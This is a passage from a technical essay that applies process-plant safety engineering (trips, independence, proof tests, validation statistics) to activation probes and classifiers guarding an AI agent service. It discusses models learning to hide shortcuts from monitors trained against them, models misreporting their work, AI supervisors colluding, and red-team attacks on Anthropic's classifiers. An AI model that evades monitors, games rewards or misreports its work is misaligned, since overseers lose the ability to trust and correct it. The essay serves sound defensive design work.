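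False refusals grew even more. Run separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts between them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Detectors that only read the text or activations should avoid this interaction, but the service would still need to test its detectors together.

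The guard model's miss rate and its correlation with the other safeguards both depend on the attacker, so a designer can't reuse values measured against one attacker for another. The guard model missed only 3% of attacks of the first kind, which made it seem like the only dependable safeguard, but it missed 19% of a second kind of automated attack that made about a thirtieth as many attempts.

### Failure modes shared by alignment methods

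The model's trained refusals come before any detector, so common-cause failure matters for them too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods for making models safe against seven conditions that might defeat them. It gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated.

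Three of the methods train a model on feedback: from people, from another AI, or from a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail under the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general.
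- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

In the two methods that use AI feedback or a weaker AI supervisor, the AI systems might also collude. Using these methods together may therefore add less safety than using the same number of independent methods.

Representation engineering, which reads or changes a model's activations and includes circuit-breaker training, fails under a different set of conditions. In Dung and Mai's table, only two of the seven conditions, early pretence and poor generalisation, cause it to fail. This gives some support to combining trained refusals with a safeguard based on activations. However, both conditions also cause the feedback methods to fail, so the combination would still have common causes of failure.

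Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measured failures. A shared failure condition also doesn't determine how strongly two methods' failures correlate. Both might generalise poorly but go wrong on different requests, so one would still catch some of what the other missed. The analysis covers methods that shape the model itself, not separate monitors, so it doesn't directly assess a probe that halts generation. An engineer could use the table to find common causes worth testing, much as a plant uses SINTEF's checklists, but couldn't get a value for β from it.

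## Keeping the trip independent of the model it guards

A plant's control system can cause an accident, as when the tank's gauge sticks, and the trip then has to work without the control system. IEC therefore requires the two systems to be separate and independent enough that the trip's integrity doesn't suffer, unless the control system meets the safety standard.

### How plants separate control from safety

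The separation covers sensors, valves, logic solvers and wiring. Each of the trip's field devices normally has its own wires to the logic solver, and write protection prevents accidental remote changes to a digital sensor's settings. A trip that needs power to act also needs a supply that keeps working when the control system's supply fails.

Under IEC's definition, a trip is adequately independent only if neither a fault in the ordinary functions nor anyone reprogramming them can make it fail dangerously. For example, an operator's screen can show the trip's status, but nobody can use it to change the trip's program.

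The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes four arrangements of a plant's control system and its trip, which differ in how much the two may share. Air-gapped systems share no network or workstation and often come from different suppliers. Interfaced systems add a simple data link. Integrated systems share a network and sometimes an engineering workstation. Common systems use the same logic solver for both jobs. Integrated systems were spreading by 2017, while common ones were still rare. The more the two systems share, the more likely the same team is to design and modify both, so the association asks for separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate engineers. Separation also makes routine work easier, because plants change their control systems far more often than their trips and can do so more freely if the trip isn't affected.

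In 2017, attackers moved through the networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed Triton malware on its safety controllers, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the resulting automatic shutdown led investigators to the intrusion.

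### When a trip may share a sensor

Many existing plants share sensors and valves between control and safety systems, often using a splitter to send one sensor's signal to both, according to Emerson Automation Experts, a site about the equipment maker's products. Sharing reduces the equipment and wiring needed. IEC permits it if a failure of the control system can't compromise the trip. For example, a trip's pressure reading can appear on an operator's display, because an error in the display doesn't move a valve.

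Sharing a component between the controller and the trip becomes dangerous when one fault can both start the accident and stop the trip from acting. Kenexis' *Sharing BPCS SIS Field Equipment* gives the example of a fired heater, where a single transmitter measures the flow through the heated tubes. Suppose the transmitter freezes at a reading above the set point. The controller closes the flow valve to bring the reading down, but the reading never changes, so the valve closes completely. The trip should now cut off the fuel, but it relies on the same frozen transmitter, so the burners keep heating tubes with no flow.

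IEC allows this arrangement only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Kenexis argues that the analysis has to be a calculation, because the transmitter's failure now leads straight to the accident. Suppose the transmitter freezes at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 0.0088 times a year, and a fully separate trip would have a PFD of 0.01. Then

accidents a year with a separate trip = 0.0088 × 0.01 = 0.000088

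accidents a year with a shared transmitter = 0.0088

If the plant can tolerate one such accident in 10,000 years, the separate trip meets the target and the shared transmitter misses it by a factor of 88. Kenexis recommends buying the second transmitter, which usually costs less than the analysis.

### What a probe shares with the guarded model

For an internal-state trip, the model's trained refusals correspond to the control system. The table lists what a typical probe shares with the model and, for each item, a fault that could both cause a demand and disable the trip.

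| Shared element | Fault that would defeat both |
|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals and shifts its activations, so the probe misreads them |
| Activations | A disguised request produces much the same activations as a harmless one, so the model complies and the probe's score stays low |
| Serving hardware | A faulty chip corrupts the activations, which changes the model's behaviour and the probe's scores |
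| Training data | A kind of attack is missing or mislabelled, so neither the model nor the probe learns to respond to it |
| Release pipeline | One wrong setting releases a test model without its safety training, along with a probe made for another model |
| Team | The same people assume that a leaked key always appears whole, so they prepare neither safeguard for keys sent in pieces |

A designer can separate most of these, at some cost, but a probe always needs the model's activations. Many attacks succeed even though the activations differ from those for a harmless request, and the probe can catch those attacks. Other attacks leave no usable warning in the activations, and the effect is the same as with the frozen transmitter.

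Let q be the share of demands with no usable warning. The probe's miss rate m can't be lower than q, however well its developers train it. For the agent service, one such leak a month would exceed the limit. When Wang and colleagues prompted models directly, the models misjudged up to 4% of requests. A q of 4% would be four times what the service allows, and q could be higher in practice because attackers word their requests less plainly.

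Training data can create the same problem less obviously. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from a classifier they had made by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that the probe guarded. If Sonnet 4 fails to recognise some way of disguising harmful requests, the classifier may label those requests harmless, and the probe then learns to let through the requests that the model is least likely to refuse. People could never label so many exchanges as cheaply as the classifier. Fine-tuning probably closes some of these gaps, but test labels from the same classifier wouldn't reveal the ones that remain.

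A fault in the weights can both increase demands on the trip and make its probe miss more of them, and these effects multiply. Duan cites earlier work in which fine-tuning undermined models' safety training, and fine-tuning also makes many probes stale. Suppose an update doubled the service's demands to 100 a month and raised the probe's miss rate from 0.01 to 0.11. Leaks would rise from 0.5 to 11 a month.

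Serving hardware is less of a concern because a crash only makes the gateway hold calls. Corrupted activations are harder to notice, but the service's regular test with a recorded leak should reveal them if the test runs on the same server.

### Five designs, from most shared to least

| Design | What it shares with the guarded model | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-breaker training | Everything | No link to break and no monitor to crash | No part that anyone can freeze, replace or test alone |
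| Probe in the same process | Weights, activations, software and hardware | A score for every token at almost no cost | One software fault, or one person with access to the server, can disable it |
| Probe on separate hardware | Weights and activations | Its own software and access controls | Activations have to travel between machines, and the model's server has to send the right ones |
| Separate model that reads the text | The text, and often the developer and some training data | It keeps working when the guarded model changes | It costs more and misses what the text doesn't show |
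| Fixed rules on actions | The proposed action | Anyone can read the rules and test them | They catch only what somebody thought to write down |

Circuit-breaker training would count as part of ordinary control under the rules of process safety. IEC limits the risk reduction from an ordinary control system to a factor of less than 10, partly because the same system may have started the accident. The Kenexis podcast discusses a further limit of two ordinary-control items in any one accident scenario. A designer who adopted both limits couldn't reach a demanding risk-reduction target by adding more safeguards inside the same weights, however well each performed in tests.

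A probe that runs in the same process as the model resembles the common architecture, where one logic solver runs both control and safety. Developers have good reason to start with this design. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes introducing probes at Google as a complex change that touched many parts of the infrastructure, and running them on a second set of machines would add to the work.

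The volume of data is the main obstacle to moving the probe off the model's server. Suppose the agent's model has 60 layers, with 5,000 numbers per token in each layer and 2 bytes per number. A probe that reads every layer needs 600 kilobytes per token, or 36 megabytes for a 60-token tool call. The service makes 20 million calls a month, so the probe would need 720 terabytes a month. A probe that reads one layer would need 12 terabytes. The designer could instead calculate the scores on the model's server and send only those, but anyone who could alter that server could also alter the scores.

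A separate text model needs no activations, and Duan notes that developers can more easily reuse it when the guarded model changes. Running one used to be expensive. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that text classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. A separate model isn't always independent. One of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues paired with their probe was built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which comes from the same company as the guarded model and may have learned from much of the same data. In a cascade like Anthropic's, the classifier also never receives what the probe misses.

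Fixed rules have the least in common with the model. A planted instruction can change the address in an agent's outgoing call, but it can't add that address to the gateway's approved list. Under IEC's requirements, a plant that wants to use a general-purpose industrial controller for SIL 2 functions because of its good service record must show that the system doesn't use artificial intelligence. A gateway with a list of addresses could meet that condition, but a probe couldn't. However, a list can't stop an agent from posting a key to an approved site where strangers can read it.

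### Why a monitor should not train the model

Developers may also want to use a good probe in training, penalising the model whenever the probe's score is high. This training may stop the harmful behaviour, or it may change the activations so that the same behaviour scores lower. Both outcomes reduce the penalty equally, so a low score after training is much weaker evidence of safety.

The same thing can happen without any penalty. Suppose a developer stages the same attacks on two versions of a model, and each version leaks a key 100 times. The probe flags 99 leaks in one version and 90 in the other. If the developer releases the version with fewer alarms, its leaks will get past the probe ten times as often as the other version's would.

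IEC allows operating information to pass between the control system and the trip. For applications that need a trip's data, the FBI recommends one-way gateways, which let readings out and keep commands from getting in. That is enough for a petrol tank, because petrol doesn't adapt to the readings. The designer of an internal-state trip also has to control where the readings go, because a model in training adapts to them.

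Google published an example of this effect in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

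If 100 shortcuts at the start of training became 126 by the end, the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed at least those. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model. It also concerned reasoning text, not activations, so the size of the effect could be quite different for a probe. However, research summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier* found that models can be trained so that activation monitors miss their behaviour.

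Shah and Farquhar don't rule out all training on reasoning text, and their team has developed a framework for deciding when it is safe. A trip's designer has less reason to take the risk, because the developers can train the model on other signals.

### The case for sharing anyway

A designer could avoid most of these problems by never reading activations. The argument for reading them is that some dangers don't appear in the text, so only a trip that shares the model's internal state would catch them.

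*Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, provides some evidence for this. It found that when models misreported their work, their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive. In a typical line, the model just announced a summary of what it had done. Newer designs may put even less of their reasoning into words. According to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. TNW (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

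But the misreporting study doesn't show that a probe would do better. It leaves unclear how much of the behaviour was intentional and how much was habit, and if it was habit, there may be no hidden plan for a probe to find. Shah and Farquhar also argue that a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a hard task, so the text should be informative in the cases that matter most. However, they think this could stop being true and are preparing for models whose reasoning nobody can read.

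The argument for letting a trip rely on the model's activations is stronger for some hazards than for others. A stolen key has to leave through the gateway, where a rule can check the destination address without any information about the model. No similar check exists for a chatbot's disguised answer about a dangerous synthesis, so activations may be the best signal available.

Where a checkpoint exists, it can partly offset the weakness of a shared sensor if it also stops leaks that give the probe no usable warning.

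### Requirements for the agent service

| Requirement | Fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| The probe's weights and threshold stay frozen between approved changes, and the model's team can read them but not alter them | Someone adjusts the trip while working on the model |
| No gradient passes from the probe to the model, and no reward or training-data filter uses its scores | Training teaches the model to score low |
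| Developers don't choose between versions of the model by counting the probe's alarms | They release the version that the probe reads worst |
| People, or a model unrelated to the guarded one, label the test data | The labels have the same gaps as the model |
| Someone outside the model's team approves every change to the trip | One team's mistake affects both safeguards |
| The pipeline won't release a model until someone has checked the probe on that exact version | A new model runs with an old probe |
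| The gateway runs on its own machines, under accounts that neither the agent nor the model's team can use | A fault or intruder on the model's server disables the final element |
| At least one layer reads no model state and checks every outgoing call, whatever the probe's score | The activations give no warning |

Approval has to cover more than the code. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) recommends configuration control over hardware, software, data, algorithm development, outside libraries and AI tools. For the probe, this would include its training examples and the model that labelled them. A new labelling model could change which leaks the probe catches even if the service's software stayed the same.

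Some developers will still want to use a probe in training. Choosing a separate probe from the trip's doesn't by itself keep the trip independent, because both probes read the same activations, and training that lowers one's score may lower the other's. Developers who do this should treat the trip's probe as unproven until it passes a new test on staged leaks.

The FBI also advises plants to show operators an alarm whenever a safety controller's key switch is set to allow programming. The service could do the same whenever anyone has permission to change the probe, its threshold or the approved list.

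## Validating the trip before it goes into service

Engineers have to show that a petrol tank's trip works before anyone fills the tank. Under IEC 61511, they test the installed trip against its specification, and a team that includes at least one outsider then judges whether the result is safe enough. An internal-state trip can go through the same steps. The hard part is estimating how often the probe will miss a leak in service, because that rate depends on leaks nobody has seen yet.

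### Factory test, site validation and assessment

Many projects start with a factory acceptance test, in which engineers run the logic solver and its software on a bench before installing them. The first edition of the IEC standard recommends this test but does not require it. Errors are easier to correct at this stage, but for each correction engineers need to analyze which safety functions it affects and how much to retest. Changing one interlock in a plant controller may not affect the others, but retraining a probe can change all its weights, so engineers have to repeat every test.

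A factory test for the agent service could run recorded tasks through a copy of the probe and the gateway, but it would miss some faults. For example, the developers might have trained the probe on the model's thirtieth layer, while the production software counts layers from zero, so its "layer 30" is the thirty-first. The probe would pass every recorded test but read the wrong layer in production, so its live scores would mean very little.

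Site validation should catch such a fault because it covers the whole installed loop, from sensor to final element. The table applies the main items on the IEC's list to the service.

| What IEC requires engineers to check | Test on the agent service |
|---|---|
| Sensors, logic solver and final elements perform as specified | Stage leaks to a test address by every route an agent can use, and confirm that nothing arrives |
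| The control system doesn't disturb the trip | Run the model's servers at full load and confirm that scores still arrive within 100 milliseconds |
| The trip handles invalid readings | Send missing, late and impossible scores, and confirm that each one causes a trip |
| The trip survives the loss and return of power | Stop the scoring software, restart it, and confirm that no suspended task resumes by itself |
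| Reset, bypass and manual shutdown work | Try to reset the trip from inside an agent's task, let a bypass run past its hour, and stop all tasks by hand |
| The documents match the installed system | Compare the versions of the model, probe and threshold with those in the test records |

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes validation, which shows that the trip does what its specification requires, from commissioning, which only gets the trip working. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor also judges whether the specification itself is good enough. For example, the service's specification covers credentials, which its writers took to mean passwords and access keys. A thief could also get into an account with a stolen session cookie, the small file that a website uses to remember who has logged in. The trip could pass validation with no cookies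 in the tests, but an assessor ought to notice that the specification leaves them out.

The functional safety assessment is mandatory and has five stages, from the hazard analysis to modifications years later. According to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, an equipment supplier's summary of the standards, at least the third stage must take place before start-up, and how independent the assessor must be depends on the safety integrity level (SIL). The IEC requires at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team.

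The assessors confirm, among other things, that the owner has resolved the hazard analysis recommendations, completed the validation and trained the operators. They also assess the development tools, which for a probe would include the model that labelled the training data and the program that stages the leaks. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

### How many tests without a miss

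The site tests show that the trip can stop a leak. The specification also requires the trip to miss no more than 1 leak in 100, and confirming this takes many more tests.

Suppose the probe misses each staged leak with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.01 or higher, this chance would be at most 0.99ⁿ. For it to be no more than 5%,

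n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so the developers need 299 staged leaks and no misses. The same formula gave the minimum number of safe tasks for setting a threshold. For small values of p, n is about 3/p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Tests for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

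Raising the confidence in a claimed miss rate from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while claiming a miss rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many.

The 95% describes the test rather than the probe, and means that a probe with a miss rate of 0.01 or more would pass at most 1 time in 20. A team that tries 20 probes, each just short of the target, should therefore expect about one to pass.

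Good probes can also fail. A probe with a true miss rate of 0.005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 tests without a miss, and one with a rate of 0.001 has a 74% chance. The developers can allow for this by planning more tests, since one miss in 473 or two in 628 supports the same claim as none in 299, as long as they choose the number of tests before they start.

Outages and stale probes also count against the allowance of 0.01, so the probe's miss rate has to be lower than that. If the developers reserve 0.002 for those failures, they have to show a miss rate of at most 0.008, which takes 373 tests without a miss.

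### When the tests prove less than they seem to

Rephrasing test cases with a language model adds little evidence for the claimed miss rate. Staging a few hundred leaks by hand is slow, so developers may write 30 and have a model rephrase each one ten ways, which makes 300 cases. If the probe always catches or misses all ten versions together, the 300 cases are equivalent to 30 tests, and 30 passes rule out only miss rates above 9.5%. Gao's browser experiment had a similar problem because its thousands of scored actions came from a few dozen templates. The rephrased cases are still worth running, since any miss they expose is useful.

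The test cases also have to resemble the demands in service. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

The agent service can't rely on collecting real leaks, because most go unnoticed. Even if it found all 50 every month, collecting 299 would take six months. So its developers have to stage leaks, which means guessing what real ones look like. With the usual mix, 239 of the 299 staged leaks would come from planted instructions and 60 from the agent's own mistakes. But 60 passes rule out only miss rates above 4.9% for mistakes, so the overall result could be badly wrong if mistakes came to make up a larger share of leaks. Staging 299 leaks of each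 kind avoids this problem, because the claim then holds for any mix of the two.

Validation with staged leaks doesn't cover a kind of leak that nobody thought to stage. If 1 real leak in 10 were of that kind and the probe missed 30% of those, the misses alone would add 0.03 to the probability of failure on demand (PFD), three times the target.

Suppose the probe misses two staged leaks and the developers retrain it on them. It will probably catch both next time, but that is weak evidence that it will catch other leaks. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be a long run without failures afterwards. The developers therefore need to test the retrained probe on a fresh set of 299 leaks.

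Attackers cause the largest error in the calculation because the formula assumes that demands arrive at random. Suppose the probe misses 1 ordinary demand in 1,000. Someone who tried new wordings at random would need about 1,000 attempts on average to get one through, and could then reuse it. A skilled attacker would learn from each blocked attempt and need fewer. Random tests can't show how many fewer, so developers have to hire people to try to get past the probe.

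### Very high reliability

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, and also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini explain why. They consider a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer who started with no opinion about it. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

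t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for the next 1,000 without one. Requirements for civil aircraft allowed less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. To conclude that a program has an even chance of running for 10⁹ hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it run that long without failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

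Other evidence, such as a team's record with earlier probes, helps less than people expect. If a team's first eight probes all met their targets, the ninth is comparable, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives a 90% chance that the ninth will meet its target too, which leaves a 1 in 10 chance that it won't. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good track record with a long test supports a stronger claim than either alone, but not by the several orders of magnitude that the strictest requirements would need.

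Faster computers have changed part of this argument. Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that developers can now simulate enormous numbers of tests. The limit is then how far developers can trust the test equipment, including the oracle, which decides whether each test passed. If there is a 2% chance that the service's test program would report a pass regardless of what the probe did, a million passes can hardly justify more than 98% confidence.

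Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them, such as a PFD of 10⁻⁴. What developers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can gather, so they should state each claim together with their confidence in it. The service's target of 0.01 is much less strict than the levels that worried Littlewood and Strigini. Running 299 tests, or even 2,995, takes very little computing, but it is hard to find that many independent, realistic leaks.

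### Red-teaming Anthropic's classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of Anthropic's safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Each participant looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

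The ranges in the last column are 95% intervals, calculated here on the assumption that vulnerabilities turn up at random and at a constant rate.

| Safeguard | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
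| Cascade of two language-model classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The cascade with a probe did best, but the ranges overlap. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards before testing the cascades. An improvement seems likely, but these counts alone don't prove it.

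Reading the last rate as a PFD of 0.000005, which is better than SIL 4 requires, would be a serious mistake. The red team's attempts were steps in a search, not a sample of demands, and many were probably variations on ideas that had already failed. The count of vulnerabilities also leaves out partial successes. A method that got detailed answers to four of the eight questions would not appear in the table, even though the safeguard missed four demands.

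Most importantly, the rate counts each vulnerability once, however often someone can use it. The vulnerability in the last row took 30 hours to find. Anyone who had it could expect answers to most questions of the same kind, so for that person the miss rate would be well over half.

The discovery rate is better understood as a measure of how much effort it takes to find a working attack. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the cascade that includes a probe, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. If every hour were equally likely to produce such a method, we could say with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 580 hours on average. But this figure applies only to people with similar skills and tools. Participants in the bounty programme also found no such method against the earlier cascade, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial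 effort and automated tools.

Red-teaming also finds specific faults, which a PFD doesn't. Each successful method reveals a systematic failure that the developers can correct and then test for. The agent service could hire people to try to get a staged key past the trip, and report how long the first success took. It should list that time beside the PFD in the validation report, without multiplying the two.

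### Shadow deployment

False trips are much easier to measure, because harmless tasks are plentiful. In a shadow deployment, the safeguard scores real traffic and records what it would have stopped, without stopping anything. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for the cascade with a probe came from a shadow deployment in December 2025. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate that month was at most 0.05%.

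A week would be enough to measure the false alarm rate on the agent service. The service runs about 230,000 tasks a week, and a trip exactly at its false alarm limit would flag about 230 harmless ones, give or take 30. Because the trip would score whole tasks, the count would also show how false alarms add up over a task's 20 calls. Reviewers would have to read every flagged task to separate false alarms from leaks. They could then compare any leaks they found with the staged ones to check whether the staged ones were realistic.

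About 12 real leaks would get out during the week, the same number as with no trip. The service could reduce that number by alerting a person to the highest scores.

A shadow deployment, in which the trip doesn't act, can't show how people react to being stopped. Customers whose tasks halt will try again, perhaps several times, and each retry is another chance for a false trip. Attackers get no feedback during a shadow deployment, so they have no reason to change their methods until the trip goes live. A low false-trip rate in shadow mode is therefore good evidence for the first weeks of service but weaker after that.

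### What the standards allow

Functional safety standards were slow to address learned components. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report known as TR 5469, observes that the mature standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I can meet the existing standards.
- Class II can't fully meet them, but developers can identify other methods that make up the difference.
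- Class III has no known set of methods that would be enough.

A linear probe is hard to classify under TR 5469, but class II seems the most a developer could argue for. Its arithmetic can be checked with a calculator, which suggests class I, but its weights are learned from examples and its input comes from a language model whose behaviour nobody can fully specify. TR 5469 lists the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and drift among the obstacles to validating AI, and all three affect the probe. Its developers can't specify which activations should cause a trip, even though they can specify that no key may leave.

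The next edition of IEC 61508 will address some of this. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft of Part 1, on general requirements, covers class I, and class II if developers also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to a note, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs any of the three classes. The scope of the draft of Part 3, on software, which BSI also published, appears to include class III as well, so the two drafts may be inconsistent.

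As of December 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and a catalogue entry for Part 2, on hardware, lists 13 November as the date IEC voting closes. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

TS 22440 may take longer. ISO/IEC registered its first part, which sets out the requirements, as a project in May 2024, and the worked examples were still a draft in April 2026. A developer who wants to use the class II route has to wait for the first part or use other guidance to justify the trip.

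The IET, a British engineering institution, offers interim guidance. It acknowledges that developers often don't build AI the way conventional standards recommend, and proposes closing the gap with alternative safety arguments, grouped under ten "pillars of assurance". These include data, security, human factors and maintenance as well as testing. The IET also advises caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large, and warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

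The University of York's AMLAS guidance (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is more procedural, with six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the written safety argument. The verification stage uses data that the developers haven't seen, which would stop the service's team from tuning the probe to its 299 staged leaks.

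### A SIL or a limited claim

Some engineers would conclude that no learned detector can have a safety integrity level (SIL), and the standard gives them good grounds. According to IEC, nobody can statistically quantify systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Nearly all of a probe's misses are systematic. For such failures, a SIL depends on development methods that the standard recommends, and IET argues that AI developers use different ones. Under the note in the new draft, the hardware can have a SIL, but hardware is the part of an internal-state trip least likely to fail.

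Littlewood and Strigini describe a stronger version of this objection, held by some practitioners they respect, who reject any probability for design faults and consider such numbers a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. A calculation can also show that there is little reason for confidence, which a list of good practices can't do. They find it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still don't agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about a system's reliability.

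On this view, developers can make a limited claim if they state its conditions. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) similarly argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim must state which respects and conditions it covers.

The objectors are right that a SIL label on a probe would mislead. An engineer who reads "SIL 2" on a pressure transmitter will assume that the rating holds at any plant that follows the manual, but a probe's miss rate holds only for one mix of demands and one version of the model. The objectors are less convincing if they mean that testing shows nothing. A probe that catches all 299 leaks in a test is very unlikely to miss as many as 1 in 20 leaks of that kind, provided the test leaks are independent and realistic. This is true however the standard classifies the probe's failures.

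The agent service already had a reason to claim no SIL, since its permitted leak rate is too high even for SIL 1. Its developers could make this claim instead:

- With 95% confidence, the probe misses fewer than 1 in 100 leaks of the kinds in the test plan, based on 299 independent staged leaks of each kind and no misses.
- The trip stopped no more than 1 harmless task in 1,000 during a week of real traffic.
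- The first figure doesn't apply to attackers who adapt to the trip. Four specialists who tried to defeat it got their first key out after 60 hours.
- The claim lapses when anyone changes the model, the probe, the threshold or the gateway.

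## Proof tests, bypasses and model updates

A trip that passes validation can stop working a month later without anyone noticing. A valve might seize, a technician might leave a switch disconnected, or a developer might update the model that a probe reads. Plant staff use proof tests to look for hidden faults, and they control bypasses and changes to avoid introducing new faults.

### What a proof test checks

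Under IEC 61511, proof tests aim to allow repairs that return the system to as-new condition or close to it (quoted in Green and Bell, 2017, *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*).

The test has to run from the sensor to the final element, which Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* calls "pipe-to-pipe" testing. If a technician tests the petrol tank's trip by sending a false high-level signal to the logic solver and watching a light come on, the test shows that the logic solver works, but the float may still be stuck or the valve seized. A full test would lift the float, time the valve and confirm that the flow has stopped.

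Green and Bell also want a record of how the technician found and left the equipment, and whether the trip would have worked on a real demand. Comparing records over several years can reveal a fault early. A valve that closed in 5 seconds last year and 7 seconds this year still meets an 8-second limit, but may not next year.

Few proof tests find every fault. Testing some components would destroy them; HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives the example of explosion-suppression canisters. Other tests would expose workers to toxic or pressurised material, or require stopping the process.

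### Proof-test coverage

Coverage is the fraction of hidden dangerous failures that a proof test can find. The rest stay in place until a real demand, an overhaul or the end of the equipment's life. With coverage C, failure rate λ, test interval T and lifetime L, Yokogawa's formula for a single device is

PFDavg = C·λT/2 + (1 − C)·λL/2

Take the earlier device, with λ at 0.000001 per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours). If the tests find 90% of failures and the device stays in service for 15 years (131,400 hours), then

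PFDavg = 0.9 × 0.00438 + 0.1 × 0.0657 = 0.0039 + 0.0066 = 0.0105

With perfect tests, the PFD was 0.0044. The missing 10% of coverage more than doubles it and moves the device from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The higher PFD is an average over 15 years, and in the final year the PFD is about 0.017.

| Test regime | PFDavg over 15 years | SIL band |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 100% coverage | 0.0044 | 2 |
| Yearly, 90% coverage | 0.0105 | 1 |
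| Monthly, 90% coverage | 0.0069 | 2 |
| Yearly, 95% coverage | 0.0074 | 2 |
| Yearly, 90% coverage, with an overhaul every five years that finds the rest | 0.0061 | 2 |

Testing twelve times as often helps less than one thorough overhaul every five years, because the monthly test keeps missing the same faults.

Merten (2025), in *Safety*, gives typical coverage ranges of 85–95% for pressure transmitters, 95–99% for logic solvers and 50–95% for valves. The range for valves is wide because many plants move a valve only part of the way during a test to avoid a shutdown. A partial test shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it closes tightly.

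### The switch at Buncefield

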